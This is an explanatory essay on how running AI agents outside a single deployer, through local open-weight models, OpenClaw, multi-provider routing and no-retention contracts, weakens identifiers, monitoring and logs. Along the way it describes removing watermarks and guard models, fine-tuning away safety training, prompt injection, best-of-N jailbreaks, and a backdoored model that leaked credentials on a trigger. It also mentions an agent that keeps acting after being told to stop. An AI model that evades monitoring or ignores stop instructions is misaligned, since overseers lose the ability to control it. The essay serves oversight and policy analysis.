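# Why decentralised deployment makes AI agents harder to monitor

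## What a deployer sees when it runs an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a payment form, with little human supervision. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes OpenAI's first agent, released in January 2025, which typed, clicked and scrolled in a browser much as a person would and could order groceries or book flights. Many people use an agent that a company runs for them. In decentralised deployment, people instead run agents on their own machines or assemble them from several companies' systems, so no single company sees all of an agent's inputs and outputs. This need not involve a blockchain. For comparison, this section starts with the opposite case, in which one company runs the whole agent.

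A monitor wants visibility, which *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. The paper distinguishes this from explainability, which concerns understanding why a system generated an output. A company could know which customer sent its booking agent to which airline, and at what price, without knowing why the model preferred the seven o'clock flight. Kolt thinks the two problems can also be separated in practice, because legal and technical tools can improve visibility into what agents do even while the underlying language models remain poorly understood.

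### The parties

The user gives the agent its instructions. Developers build the system. They include the company that trained the model and whoever wrote the agent software, the program that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools and memory, and carries out its actions. The compute provider supplies and maintains the hardware. A service provider maintains a website or tool that the agent uses, such as an airline's booking site. The deployer operates the AI system and serves it to users. One company can fill several of these roles, but different companies can also fill them. Chan and colleagues give the example of Microsoft, which deployed OpenAI's systems in its own products but did not develop GPT-4.

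The EU AI Act defines "deployer" differently, as whoever uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A travel agency that subscribes to an AI company's booking agent is therefore a deployer under the Act but a user in Chan and colleagues' terms. For monitoring, their sense of "deployer" is the useful one because it refers to the party that runs the system and handles the data.

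### One booking, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent for a flight from Lisbon to Oslo on 12 March for under €250, and a hotel near a conference centre. One company runs both the agent software and the model on rented hardware. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the loop works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A booking agent has different tools but can use the same loop.

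The agent software combines the user's request with standing instructions, a description of each available tool and some facts about the agent's environment, then sends the resulting prompt to the model. At this point the deployer has the full prompt, the user has only the request, and the airline and the hotel have received nothing.

In the next step, the model call, software turns the prompt into tokens (integers that stand for pieces of text), the model produces new tokens in response, and software turns those back into text. This process, called inference, runs on the compute provider's machines. The compute provider knows at least who its customer is and how much computing that customer uses. The deployer has the full prompt and output. The developer that trained the model receives the prompt only if it also serves the model, for instance when the booking company sends its model calls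 to the developer's API, the interface through which one company's software sends requests to another's.

The model's output is either a final answer or a request to use a tool. Here it is a request to search for flights. The agent software carries it out, and the airline receives data for the first time, though very little. Agents often reach outside tools through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. A sample request published with the July 2026 version of the standard (Model Context Protocol, 2026) contains the name of the tool ("search"), the search term ("otters") and the name and version of the application making the request. It names no person. Requests are deliberately narrow. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) states that a tool's server should receive only the context it needs and should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers.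 The full history stays with the host, the application that coordinates the agent. The airline therefore learns that somebody wants to fly from Lisbon to Oslo on 12 March, but not about the price limit or the hotel.

The airline's server returns a list of flights. The agent software adds the tool request and the result to the end of the prompt and calls the model again. In Codex, each call resends everything that came before, so the total data sent grows quadratically over a conversation, as Bolin concedes. Whoever receives the last call therefore receives the instruction, every tool request and every result, in order.

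Long tasks are an exception. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted. Later calls carry this condensed version, so a company that wants the full sequence must have kept the earlier calls.

The loop repeats for the payment and the hotel. The airline gets a passenger's name and card details, the bank gets a charge, and the hotel gets a name and some dates. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool request. The user sees that message and whatever else the deployer chooses to display. Of these parties, only the deployer has the entire booking pass through its systems.

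### Serving an agent and serving only a model

The deployer has that complete view only if it runs the agent software as well as the model. Chan and colleagues also count a company as a deployer if it serves only the model and leaves its customers to build agents around it, but such a company sees much less.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows the difference inside one firm. Anthropic could follow work from start to finish in Claude Code, its own coding agent, so it could measure, for example, how long the agent worked before stopping. The median was about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic had no reliable way to join separate requests into sessions for customers who had built their own agents on its API. Each request includes whatever history the customer's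 software put into it, but a customer may have several agents working on one job, with no reliable link between their requests.

Anthropic therefore sampled 998,481 individual tool calls from its API and had its model, Claude, classify each one in context. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. The company could not determine whether the financial trades in the sample took place, and it believed that many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. It also could not see whether a person later reviewed an agent's work. The percentages warrant some caution because Claude produced them and privacy constraints prevented staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand. The admission about sessions is firmer evidence because Anthropic was describing the limits of its own systems.

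### Why anyone would want the record

Chan and colleagues focus on agents in use because developers testing a model before release cannot anticipate what users will do with it. Users retrain models, connect them to new tools and write software that makes them more autonomous. Two agents with the same model can behave quite differently if they have different tools and prompts.

One worry is malicious use. An agent that can carry out a whole complex task lets a wrongdoer act without expertise, and enforcers must identify that person before they can hold them accountable. Other harms have no culprit and may take years to appear. Chan and colleagues imagine a company that tells an agent to keep finding and hiring the people who will contribute most over the long term. The agent screens résumés, conducts interviews, makes the final decision and analyses how its hires perform. Bias in this process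 could become entrenched before anyone noticed, and its worst effects might be apparent only to someone who could compare hiring across many companies.

Agents can also affect one another. Chan and colleagues give the example of automated trading programs, whose feedback loops contributed to the 2010 flash crash, and note that agents built on the same model may share weaknesses. An agent can also start other agents. The booking agent might hand the hotel search to a copy of itself, and each sub-agent can malfunction on its own. Stopping the first agent may therefore not be enough, and in 2024 Chan and colleagues knew of no method for determining when an agent had created another.

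Much of this was a prediction about future agents, and the same paper acknowledged that the agents of its day sometimes struggled with simple tasks. The concerns call for different kinds of information, which is a good reason not to rely on a single remedy. For example, enforcers pursuing a fraudster need to know who the person is. Somebody studying bias in hiring could do without names but would need years of records from many firms.

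### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

The first of the three measures that Chan and colleagues assess is the agent identifier, a mark showing that an agent is involved in an action and, in some designs, which agent it is and whose. It could be a watermark on an image or a short header on a request to an airline. The designer must decide which outputs carry the mark, who can read it, and whether it identifies a particular agent. An identifier can also link to an "agent card" with details such as safety test results, the agent's goals and permissions, and the people responsible for it. If third parties reported an agent for running financial scams, a regulator could match the identifier in the transactions to the card, then ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down. Because the agent's outputs leave through the deployer's systems, the deployer is the natural party to attach the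 mark.

Real-time monitoring means automated checking of an agent's activity as it happens. It suits clear rules, such as a spending cap, a list of forbidden tools or a ban on disclosing card numbers. The deployer of the booking agent could hold any payment above a certain amount until the user approved it, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud. A deployer with many agents could also look for problems that are visible only across several agents, such as prices that move together because agents are colluding. The deployer must read inputs and outputs but need not store them. However, real-time monitoring catches only what the deployer can recognise as a problem at the time.

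Activity logs are stored records of an agent's inputs, outputs and tool use, and they help people investigate problems that nobody recognised at the time. Kolt observes that developers can design agents to record their own activities automatically and in detail, which is an advantage over human employees. Logs can vary in detail. A deployer may have to keep them long after the agent has stopped, because some harms appear slowly, and investigators may have to combine several logs when sub-agents are involved. Tool providers, such as an airline, can keep logs too. Chan and colleagues think that a tool provider's logs may give more insight into the tool's own impacts, while the deployer's may be more useful for understanding how the tool affects the agent's overall behaviour.

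All three proposals rely on the deployer's access to an agent. Chan and colleagues note that deployers can attach identifiers, monitor agents and keep logs because they can already see what goes in and out. They do not call for immediate adoption, mainly because the same access could harm privacy and concentrate power. If agents take over much of what people do, information about agents becomes information about people, which a government or a deployer could abuse.

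### Access without retention

A deployer that can see data may choose not to keep it, and commercial customers often want this. By default, OpenAI logs all use of its API to monitor for abuse. These logs may include prompts and responses, and OpenAI ordinarily keeps them for up to 30 days. Eligible customers can have Zero Data Retention instead. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), under this arrangement the company does not retain prompts or responses after processing them, except for images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material.

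Automated monitoring continues under such terms, but it is weaker. OpenAI's existing checks for these customers evaluate each interaction separately, but the company says some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. One of its examples is an agent that keeps acting after the user tells it to stop. In August 2026 OpenAI was testing a remedy called Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related interactions while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or is encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI's staff would see only an alert's category and severity, so an investigator who needed the text would have to get it from the customer.

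Anthropic, by contrast, requires business customers to accept 30 days of data retention if they want to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). So two deployers with similar access to their customers' data can keep very different records, and even a centralised agent may leave no central log.

### When no deployer is in the middle

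Decentralised deployment, which Chan and colleagues describe as deployment that bypasses deployers, shifts the problem from retention to access. A user may download an agent and run it at home or on rented cloud machines, or may combine systems from different deployers, none of which looks significant enough alone to justify special measures. A malicious user could choose such an arrangement to avoid detection. In 2024 Chan and colleagues still expected deployers to account for a substantial share of agent activity, because the most capable models were available only through them and they might be more convenient to use than a self-run system.

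If the user runs the booking agent at home, with a model on the same computer, the loop generates the same data as before. The airline still receives the search, and the hotel still receives the reservation. But the prompt, the model's outputs and the accumulated history never leave the user's machine, and the user has to attach an identifier, run the monitoring software and keep the log. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan points out that some users may not take these precautions, and that self-monitoring does not prevent intentional misuse.

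## Ways of running agents outside a deployer's full view

An agent that no single company runs from end to end can still send data to many companies. Who receives what depends mostly on where the model and the agent software run. The records that matter here are the inputs to the model (instructions, files and tool results), its outputs, the identity of the operator (the person or organisation that sets up and runs the agent for itself), and the payments for running the agent. In every arrangement, websites and tools still receive the requests sent to them. An airline, for example, gets the passenger's name even if the agent runs on the passenger's own computer.

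### An open-weight model on the operator's own hardware

Anyone with suitable hardware can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it. The operator installs a server program that loads the model, then points the agent software to that server, on the same computer, instead of a company's API. In NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent*, this takes a few commands and an edit to a configuration file. The operator can enter any placeholder text instead of an API key, the credential that links each request to a customer's account.

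Graphics card memory limits which models people can run on their own computers. NVIDIA recommends Qwen3.6 27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, for cards with at least 24 GB of memory, and models with 9 or 12 billion parameters for cards with 12 to 16 GB. Gamers buy such cards, so a private person can run an agent without any company's continuing help.

When an operator runs a downloaded model on their own machine, that machine holds all the inputs and outputs. The model's developer and the site that supplied the download need not receive any data afterwards, and no inference bill links the operator to a particular run.

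Even when an agent's model runs locally, its other parts may be less private. According to *Where things live on disk*, a help page for the open-source agent program OpenClaw, local models keep prompts on the operator's machine, but chat messages still go through the chat company's servers. Someone who instructs a home agent through Slack or Telegram therefore shares the instructions and replies with that company. A web search tool also sends search terms off the machine.

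### An open-weight model on rented compute

An operator without a suitable graphics card can rent one. Chan and colleagues point out that businesses already get most of their computing this way, and large compute providers may be cheaper because of their scale. The operator installs the same programs, but the prompts, outputs and logs are now in the memory and on the disks of somebody else's machine. The compute provider could in principle inspect them. Even if it does not, it knows who the customer is and how they pay.

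Alternatively, the operator can pay a hosting company per call to use an open-weight model. In March 2026 Anthropic was restricting the use of its Pro and Max subscriptions in open agent programs. *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026), from Hugging Face, which distributes open models, gave affected users two alternatives. They could call an open model through a hosting service, which was faster to set up, or run one on their own hardware, which suited people who wanted privacy, no API costs and full control.

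These two routes differ in who can read the data. A company that serves an open model receives every prompt, just as Anthropic would if the customer used Claude. An investigator who knows only that an agent uses an open-weight model therefore knows little about where its records are.

### Local agent software and a hosted model: OpenClaw

Many operators keep the agent software on their own machine but call a company's model over the internet. OpenClaw can be run this way. OpenAI has since hired its creator, Peter Steinberger. According to OpenClaw, an independent non-profit foundation now looks after the project, and OpenAI is one of several donors. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists 31 projects of this general type, including OpenClaw and programs small enough for old phones and cheap microcontrollers.

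OpenClaw's central component is the Gateway, a program that runs continuously on one computer. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, the Gateway maintains all connections to chat services such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and Signal. The operator's control apps also connect to it, by default at an address that only programs on the same computer can reach. Phones and other computers can join as "nodes", which let the agent use a camera, record a screen or look up a location. The operator must approve each new device, although the Gateway may automatically accept connections from its own machine.

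Suppose the operator sends a Telegram message asking the agent to move a dentist's appointment to Thursday. Telegram's servers deliver the message to the Gateway, which assembles a prompt for the model. The prompt includes recent conversation and files from the agent's workspace, a folder on the operator's disk. One file, SOUL.md, sets out the agent's personality, while others describe the user or hold the agent's long-term memory. By default, the Gateway can insert up to 60,000 characters from these files, or roughly 10,000 English words. The company that runs the model may therefore learn a good deal about the user even from a simple request.

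When the model outputs a request to read the calendar, the Gateway opens it with credentials stored locally. The loop then continues much as in the booking example, until the Gateway sends the final answer through Telegram and saves the exchange on its own disk. The Gateway can also start scheduled jobs, so the loop may run when nobody has sent a message.

The fullest record is on the operator's disk. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* warns that transcripts can contain private messages, file contents, command output and pasted passwords. Any person or program with access to the transcript files can read them. The document advises operators who do not need long retention to delete old transcripts and logs. If the Gateway runs on a rented server, the record is on that server instead of the operator's laptop.

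Other parties have parts of the record of an agent's activity. The model company receives each prompt and output, and it has the customer's account and billing details. The chat company has the messages. By default, the OpenClaw Foundation receives only a daily update check that gives the software version, operating system and processor type, and the operator can turn this off. The developers recommend backing up the workspace to a private code repository. If the operator uses GitHub for this, a copy of the agent's memory will also be on GitHub's servers.

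A company can still monitor an agent whose software runs locally. Claude Code, like OpenClaw, runs on the user's machine, and Anthropic receives all its prompts and outputs. A company that serves a model to OpenClaw users may find monitoring harder, as Anthropic did with agents that customers had built on its API. The company receives much of the text, but it may not know which requests belong to the same task.

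### Several companies' models in one agent

An operator can also divide an agent's work among several models. In OpenClaw, the operator can change models mid-session with a short command, give a scheduled job its own model, and list fallback models, possibly from other companies, for the software to use when the first choice fails. A run can therefore pass from one company to another while the operator is away. Nous Research's *LLM and Model Providers* describes similar options for Hermes Agent, another agent program.

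The operator has a separate account and bill with each company, but a company may see more than its own share of the work, depending on what the agent software sends it. Model interfaces usually keep no memory between calls, so the software must supply whatever earlier context the model needs, including text that another company's model produced.

For example, a freelance accountant might ask an agent why a client's books do not balance, in a run that takes 120 model calls. In calls 1 to 40, company A's model sorts the client's emails and invoices. In calls 41 to 70, a local model reads the bank statements, because the accountant does not want them to leave the office. In calls 71 to 100, company B's model writes a program to compare the figures, and in calls 101 to 120, company C's model drafts a letter to the client. Each step is one model output, together with the result of any tool it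 requested.

If the software resends the full history every time, company B receives the first 70 steps in call 71, including the bank statements. Company C sees the whole run despite serving only a sixth of the calls, while company A, which serves the most, sees the least because it came first. If the model requests a tool in call 40, company A's last, the result goes to the local model in call 41, so company A doesn't see it. The software could instead resend only the last ten steps, or start a new session for each stage with a short handover note.

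| Company | Calls it serves | Steps it sees if the software resends everything | Steps it sees if the software resends the last ten | Steps it sees if each stage is a new session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–40 | 1–40 | 1–40 | 1–40 |
| B | 71–100 | 1–100 | 61–100 | 71–100 |
| C | 101–120 | 1–120 | 91–120 | 101–120 |

With the ten-step limit, company B still receives a third of the bank-statement work, but no company sees steps 41 to 60. With new sessions, the companies learn about the local stage only from the handover note. That note could still reveal a lot, for example that the client's director has been paying himself twice.

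OpenClaw usually falls between these cases. The blogger grindengineer writes in *How OpenClaw Works Behind the Scenes* that the software loads only the recent, relevant part of a conversation for each reply and summarises older material when the thread grows too long. It can also search an index of past sessions and add relevant passages to a new prompt. A detail that a local model read in one session could therefore reach a hosted model in a later one.

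In *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated*, FitzGerald (2026) argues in favour of such agents, claiming that users can rotate between model companies so that none of them accumulates a complete record of their online activity. He is right if users give each company separate tasks in separate sessions. But if the accountant's software rotated through the four models call by call and sent the full history each time, each company would serve 30 calls and see at least 117 of the 120 steps. The accountant would have created three nearly complete records instead of one. FitzGerald also praises locally stored memory for letting users change models without starting over, which is possible because the new model receives the old context.

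A long history sent by agent software is weaker evidence than a company's own logs. The company knows what its model produced, but it relies on the software for the record of earlier steps. The software may have shortened or edited that record, and nothing in an ordinary request proves which model wrote each part.

A routing service can also bring together activity that would otherwise be split across several companies. OpenRouter, for example, lets operators reach many companies' models through one account. If all three hosted models in the accountant's run went through such a service, every hosted call would pass through one firm's servers, and that firm would have one customer record and one bill.

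### No-retention contracts and confidential computing

An operator who wants to use a leading hosted model can ask the company not to keep the operator's data, as OpenAI's eligible API customers can. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, qualifying organisations can also choose how long OpenAI keeps their business data. OpenAI does not train its models on business data by default, but a company can keep a prompt for a month without training on it.

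Press reports differ on whether Anthropic requires 30-day data retention. Axios reported the requirement in August 2026, but according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, the company had reversed course two weeks later. Anthropic's own terms fall between these two accounts.

The requirement began on 9 June 2026 and applies to the company's "Mythos-class" models, which include Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company deletes prompts and outputs after the 30 days unless its automated systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. Staff cannot read the conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged material, and the system records each access in a log they cannot alter. The change affected only organisations that previously had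 zero retention, because Anthropic already kept other customers' data. For customers who use the models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the retained data stays with the cloud company.

Anthropic's reason was that checks on single requests miss some attacks, a problem OpenAI also described. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards.

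The 30-day retention minimum is still the default in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, whose latest entries are dated 9 November 2026, but eligible customers can now use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with zero retention in their own internal business applications. This exception is temporary, Anthropic can withdraw it, and it does not mention the Mythos models, which only approved partners can use. Anthropic's real-time checks continue with or without retention. Axios therefore described the rule that still applies by default, while CX Today's title is overstated.

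The exception is meant to last until customers can move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system Anthropic began to introduce in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a plan in which a customer can store the monitoring data in its own cloud account and control the encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of activity for signs of serious misuse, such as cyberattacks or stolen credentials, and alert the customer's staff. No Anthropic employee has to read the text. The customer therefore holds a log that would not exist under ordinary zero retention, and an investigator would have to ask the customer for it, as with the system OpenAI was testing in August.

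A company that offers a no-retention contract still keeps records of which customer sent a request and what that customer owes. "No logging" may also permit brief storage. In 2024, Chan and colleagues noted that Google's version kept logs for 72 hours.

With such a contract, the customer has to trust the company to behave as promised. Confidential computing replaces part of that trust with hardware. The processor encrypts a protected area of memory so that the machine's owner and other programs on the machine cannot read it. Before sending a prompt, the customer's software asks the processor for an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the program in the protected area. If it is the expected program, the customer's software encrypts the prompt so that only that program can read it. The program decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the reply.

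How much the company that owns the machine can learn depends on what the protected program does. If the program keeps no log, the company can see the account, the bill, and the time and size of each request, but not the text. If the program includes a safety check, it could report a suspected cyberattack without revealing the conversation. The customer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever inspected the program, and security researchers have broken protections of this kind. The same technique can hide an open-weight model's prompts from the owner of a rented machine.

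### Peer-to-peer and blockchain networks

A peer-to-peer network can run a model on computers that belong to many unrelated people. In one design, each request goes to a single participant's machine, and its owner can read the request unless something like confidential computing prevents it. In another, each machine holds a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the next. No participant needs hardware large enough for the whole model, but the machines with the first layers work on something very close to the original text, and owners of later machines may be able to reconstruct parts of it from the numbers they receive. An operator who uses such a network avoids one company's view but may expose the prompts to strangers, who may know the operator only by a network address.

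Blockchains usually play a different part, handling an agent's payments. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep identical copies of. To pay somebody, the agent software signs a transaction with a secret key. The computers check the signature and the balance, then add the transaction to the ledger. On a typical public blockchain, they can do this because everyone can see the paying address, the receiving address and the amount. Some networks use cryptography to hide these details, but the best-known ones do not.

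Suppose the booking agent pays 20 digital dollars for a set of historical fares. Anyone can look up the payment and every other transaction by the same address, even years later. The ledger does not record the operator's name, although an exchange that sold the operator the currency may have it. An ordinary payment also does not show whether a person or a program signed it.

The ledger also doesn't record the reason for the purchase, because the model ran somewhere else. Many computers on a blockchain repeat each computation to check the result. If they all repeated every call to a model with billions of parameters, even a simple booking would be extremely expensive. Copying long prompts to every machine would add to the cost, and any prompt put on a public ledger would be permanently public. The agent software therefore normally runs the model on the operator's computer, through a company's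 API or on a peer-to-peer network, and sends only the finished transaction to the blockchain. A "blockchain agent" is often one of the other arrangements with a public payment record added.

Some designs also publish a hash of the prompt, a short fingerprint computed from its text. If the operator later hands over the prompt, an investigator can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody has changed the text. The hash is of little use if the operator has deleted the prompt.

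### Who holds what

The table below leaves out chat services, websites and other tools, which receive their own part of the data in every arrangement. Two arrangements have two rows each because the records differ.

| Arrangement | Inputs and outputs | Operator's identity | Payment records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on own hardware | Operator | Nobody needs it to run the model | None for inference |
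| Open-weight model on a rented machine | Operator, on hardware that the compute provider controls | Compute provider | Compute provider |
| Local agent software, hosted model | Operator has the full record; the model company receives what the software sends | Model company | Model company |
| Several companies' models | Operator has the full record; each company receives its own calls and any earlier context in them | Each company separately, or a routing service | Each company separately, or a routing service |
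| Hosted model, no-retention contract | Operator, if it keeps them; the model company processes them but does not store them, with some exceptions | Model company | Model company |
| Hosted model, confidential computing | Operator; the model company cannot read them if the protected program keeps no log | Model company | Model company |
| Peer-to-peer network | Operator; participants may see some or all of the text | Possibly nobody | Depends on the network; sometimes a public ledger |
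| Agent with blockchain payments | Depends on where the model runs; transactions are public | Possibly an exchange | Public ledger |

In most rows of the table, only the operator can have the complete record, and the operator may delete it. The companies that know the operator's name often have only part of the text, or none.

### Why people choose these arrangements

Most of the reasons for running agents outside a deployer's view are unrelated to evading oversight. One is privacy, because a company that runs someone's agent can learn a great deal about that person. FitzGerald observes that advertisers once needed data brokers and tracking cookies to build such profiles. An agent with access to email, photographs and medical records gives one company the same information, and OpenAI has already introduced advertising to ChatGPT. Storing the agent's memory and running its model locally removes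 the need for that company.

Businesses have a less speculative version of this worry. Many of Anthropic's customers told the company that they operate under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Anthropic says it designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers, including several of the largest American banks. This account comes from a company with a product to promote, and OpenAI's competing offer in August probably added pressure. Even so, Anthropic began to relax the retention rule less than three months after introducing it for safety reasons. Customers evidently cared enough about custody of their data to make it change its plans.

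Cost also matters, but it is harder to generalise about. Hugging Face told users that open models would usually cost a fraction of what they had been paying, though it has an interest in people using them. A local model has no API fees, but somebody must buy the graphics card and pay for electricity. That expense may be justified for an agent that runs all day, but probably not for one used twice a year. An operator with several models can also save money by sending routine work to a cheaper one.

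One reason to run an open-weight model locally is control, as Anthropic's restrictions in March showed. An operator who depends on one company's subscription can lose access when the terms change, whereas a model already on the operator's disk keeps working. FitzGerald adds that agents learn their users' habits over time, which makes it harder to switch to another agent. OpenClaw stores memories as files that people can read, edit and take with them. FitzGerald thinks users of commercial agents should at least have a right to export their memories and chat histories in a similar form.

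He also worries that companies will use agents to favour their own products. Google has already been fined €2.4 billion for placing rival shopping services below its own in search results. A search page at least shows some alternatives, while an agent may recommend a single product without explaining why. A model in a modular agent can still favour its maker's partners, but an operator who suspects this can quickly put the same question to another company's model.

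The drawback of independence is that the operator becomes responsible for security. Li and colleagues consider agents like OpenClaw insecure by default, because they read untrusted content, act without waiting for approval, accept add-ons from third parties and often have access to files and credentials. A hidden instruction in a web page can redirect such an agent, an attack known as prompt injection. FitzGerald acknowledges that attackers have used both this method and malicious add-ons against OpenClaw, and that a single company responsible for the whole system could manage the risks more easily.

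The most private set-up may also be the easiest to attack. FitzGerald suggests small open-weight models for sensitive tasks, but OpenClaw's developers strongly recommend large models for any agent that can use tools, because small or heavily compressed ones are more vulnerable to prompt injection. An operator with an ordinary graphics card cannot follow both recommendations. For those who still want a small model, the developers recommend sandboxing its tools and limiting it to a short list of them.

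## How identifiers, monitoring and logs fail without a deployer

An operator who takes over an agent's security also takes over the deployer's work of identifying the agent, monitoring it and logging its activity. The developers of the model and the agent software can provide tools for this, but the operator decides whether to use them.

Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA warn companies that developers often distribute open-weight models as bare files, without the guardrails and security monitoring that often come with hosted models. Anyone who has the files can alter or remove the model's safety behaviour, and the provider's safeguards are "no longer universally enforceable".

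### Identifiers become optional

A deployer can add an identifying header to every request its agents send. When an agent runs on the operator's machine, the agent software has to add the header, and the operator has to leave that feature switched on. The programming is easy, but operators have little reason to send an identifier unless a website requires one, because it mostly benefits other people. An airline may block a booking if it learns that a program is making it, and a fraudster's identifier is evidence against the fraudster.

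A plain header is also easy to fake, since the sender can write any name in it. Chan and colleagues therefore think that unique identifiers may need cryptographic proof of an agent's origin. A deployer could vouch for its own agents, but an operator without a deployer needs someone else to vouch for theirs. The paper suggests independent certifiers, inspired by Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues free certificates to websites and has helped to spread encrypted browsing. With such open-source tools, people could identify their agents without relying on a deployer.

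Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a web address, but not that the website is trustworthy. Similarly, a certifier of agents could confirm that two requests came from the holder of the same key, but it would probably have to take the operator's word for the agent's goals and permissions. Chan and colleagues suggest that courts or regulators could give operators a reason to take part by considering compliance when deciding who is liable for harm an agent causes.

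### Marks built into model weights

A developer who cannot rely on operators to label their agents can try to build a mark into the model itself, such as a text watermark, which is a statistical pattern in the model's word choices. In one common design, a secret rule divides the possible next tokens into two groups, and the model chooses slightly more often from the favoured group. Readers do not notice, but somebody who knows the rule can check for the pattern by counting the favoured tokens.

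Suppose the tokens that a watermark favours make up half of ordinary text and 60% of watermarked text. A passage of 200 tokens would then contain about 100 favoured tokens on average without the watermark and 120 with it. The standard deviation of the count is about 7, so a count of 120 would suggest a watermark. In 20 tokens, the expected counts are 10 and 12, with a standard deviation of about 2, so the detector can't distinguish them. Watermarks therefore suit essays better than the short requests that agents send to tools. A flight search may contain only two airport codes and a date, and the model can't replace them with favoured tokens.

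On a hosted service, the company's server can apply a watermark's secret rule as the model generates text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that people who run the model themselves can disable this kind of watermark, because it depends on special decoding software. Researchers have therefore tried to train the watermark into the model's parameters, so that it appears when ordinary software runs the model.

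A fingerprint identifies a model rather than the text it produces. The developer might train the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question, or add a faint pattern to its parameters. To check for the fingerprint, an investigator has to ask the model the question or examine the file containing its parameters. An investigator who can see only the agent's actions, such as hotel bookings, may be unable to do either.

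Any such mark has to survive the changes people make to a model after downloading it. They may compress it to fit a smaller graphics card, train it further on their own data (fine-tuning), or combine its parameters with those of another model (merging). Casper and colleagues report, from a 2025 evaluation, that current watermarks can become undetectable after changes like these.

Watermarks survived compression better in more recent tests. *OpenStamp* (2026) compares a new watermark for open models with several others, mainly by the share of watermarked texts that a detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts. That share remained high for all the methods after two common forms of compression. Further training of a marked model, Llama-2-7B, weakened all the watermarks, although the new one remained the easiest to detect. Llama-2-7B dates from 2023 and is small by current standards,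 so the results may not carry over to the models people now use for agents.

*OpenStamp* also points to a problem that matters particularly for agents, because most of what they produce is responses to instructions. After further training on instructions, a watermark can remain strong in general text but weaken in such responses.

*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) presents a partial remedy for merging. The researchers merged fine-tuned versions of a watermarked model and found the watermark easier to detect in the merged model than in one they had only fine-tuned. The method did not reduce the model's performance before merging. But people often make several changes to a model in a row, and Casper and colleagues note that there is no standard test for combinations such as compression followed by fine-tuning.

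Even a watermark that could not be removed would show only which model wrote a text. Thousands of operators may run that model, and all their outputs would carry the same watermark. A deployer's identifier, by contrast, can lead to one agent and its user.

Developers also report little use of these techniques. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of open models released in 2025, along with that of several image and video models commonly used for deepfakes. None of it mentioned methods for tracing a model's origin. Some developers may use such methods without reporting them, but outsiders cannot look for a mark they do not know about.

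### Monitoring becomes software that the operator can leave out

A deployer can place a check between the model and its tools, such as a program that holds any payment over €500. When operators run the model on their own machines, they have to install that check themselves. Developers sometimes supply a guard model, a second model that screens prompts and responses for misuse. Casper and colleagues say that anyone with access to the model can trivially disable such external safeguards.

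Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) agree in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that develops open-weight models. They still recommend guard models, arguing that these help to prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated wrongdoers and give other developers a starting point for their own safety systems. An operator who wants protection from an agent's mistakes may well leave a guard model on.

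An operator's incentive to run a safeguard depends on who would be harmed without it. A spending cap protects the operator's money. A check that stops the agent from sending strangers unwanted messages protects those strangers, but it uses the operator's computing time and gives the operator false alarms to deal with. On a single graphics card, a guard model also leaves less memory for the main model.

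If the operator installs no external check, the model's own safety training remains, but people can remove that too. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Tse and colleagues note that modifying the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which limits who can do it. But once a skilled team publishes an altered version, other people can download it. Even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can weaken a model's safety training, so an operator may remove safeguards without meaning to.

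A conscientious operator may also be unable to monitor an agent properly. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery altered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, so that a hidden trigger changed its behaviour. When the researchers ran the model inside OpenAI's Codex software, it handed over a project's credentials after encountering the trigger. The researchers think almost none of the tools firms now run would detect such an alteration. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise firms to check a cryptographic signature on the downloaded file, because testing cannot establish that it is the file the developer published. A signature helps only if the developer has provided one, and it does not reveal flaws in the original model.

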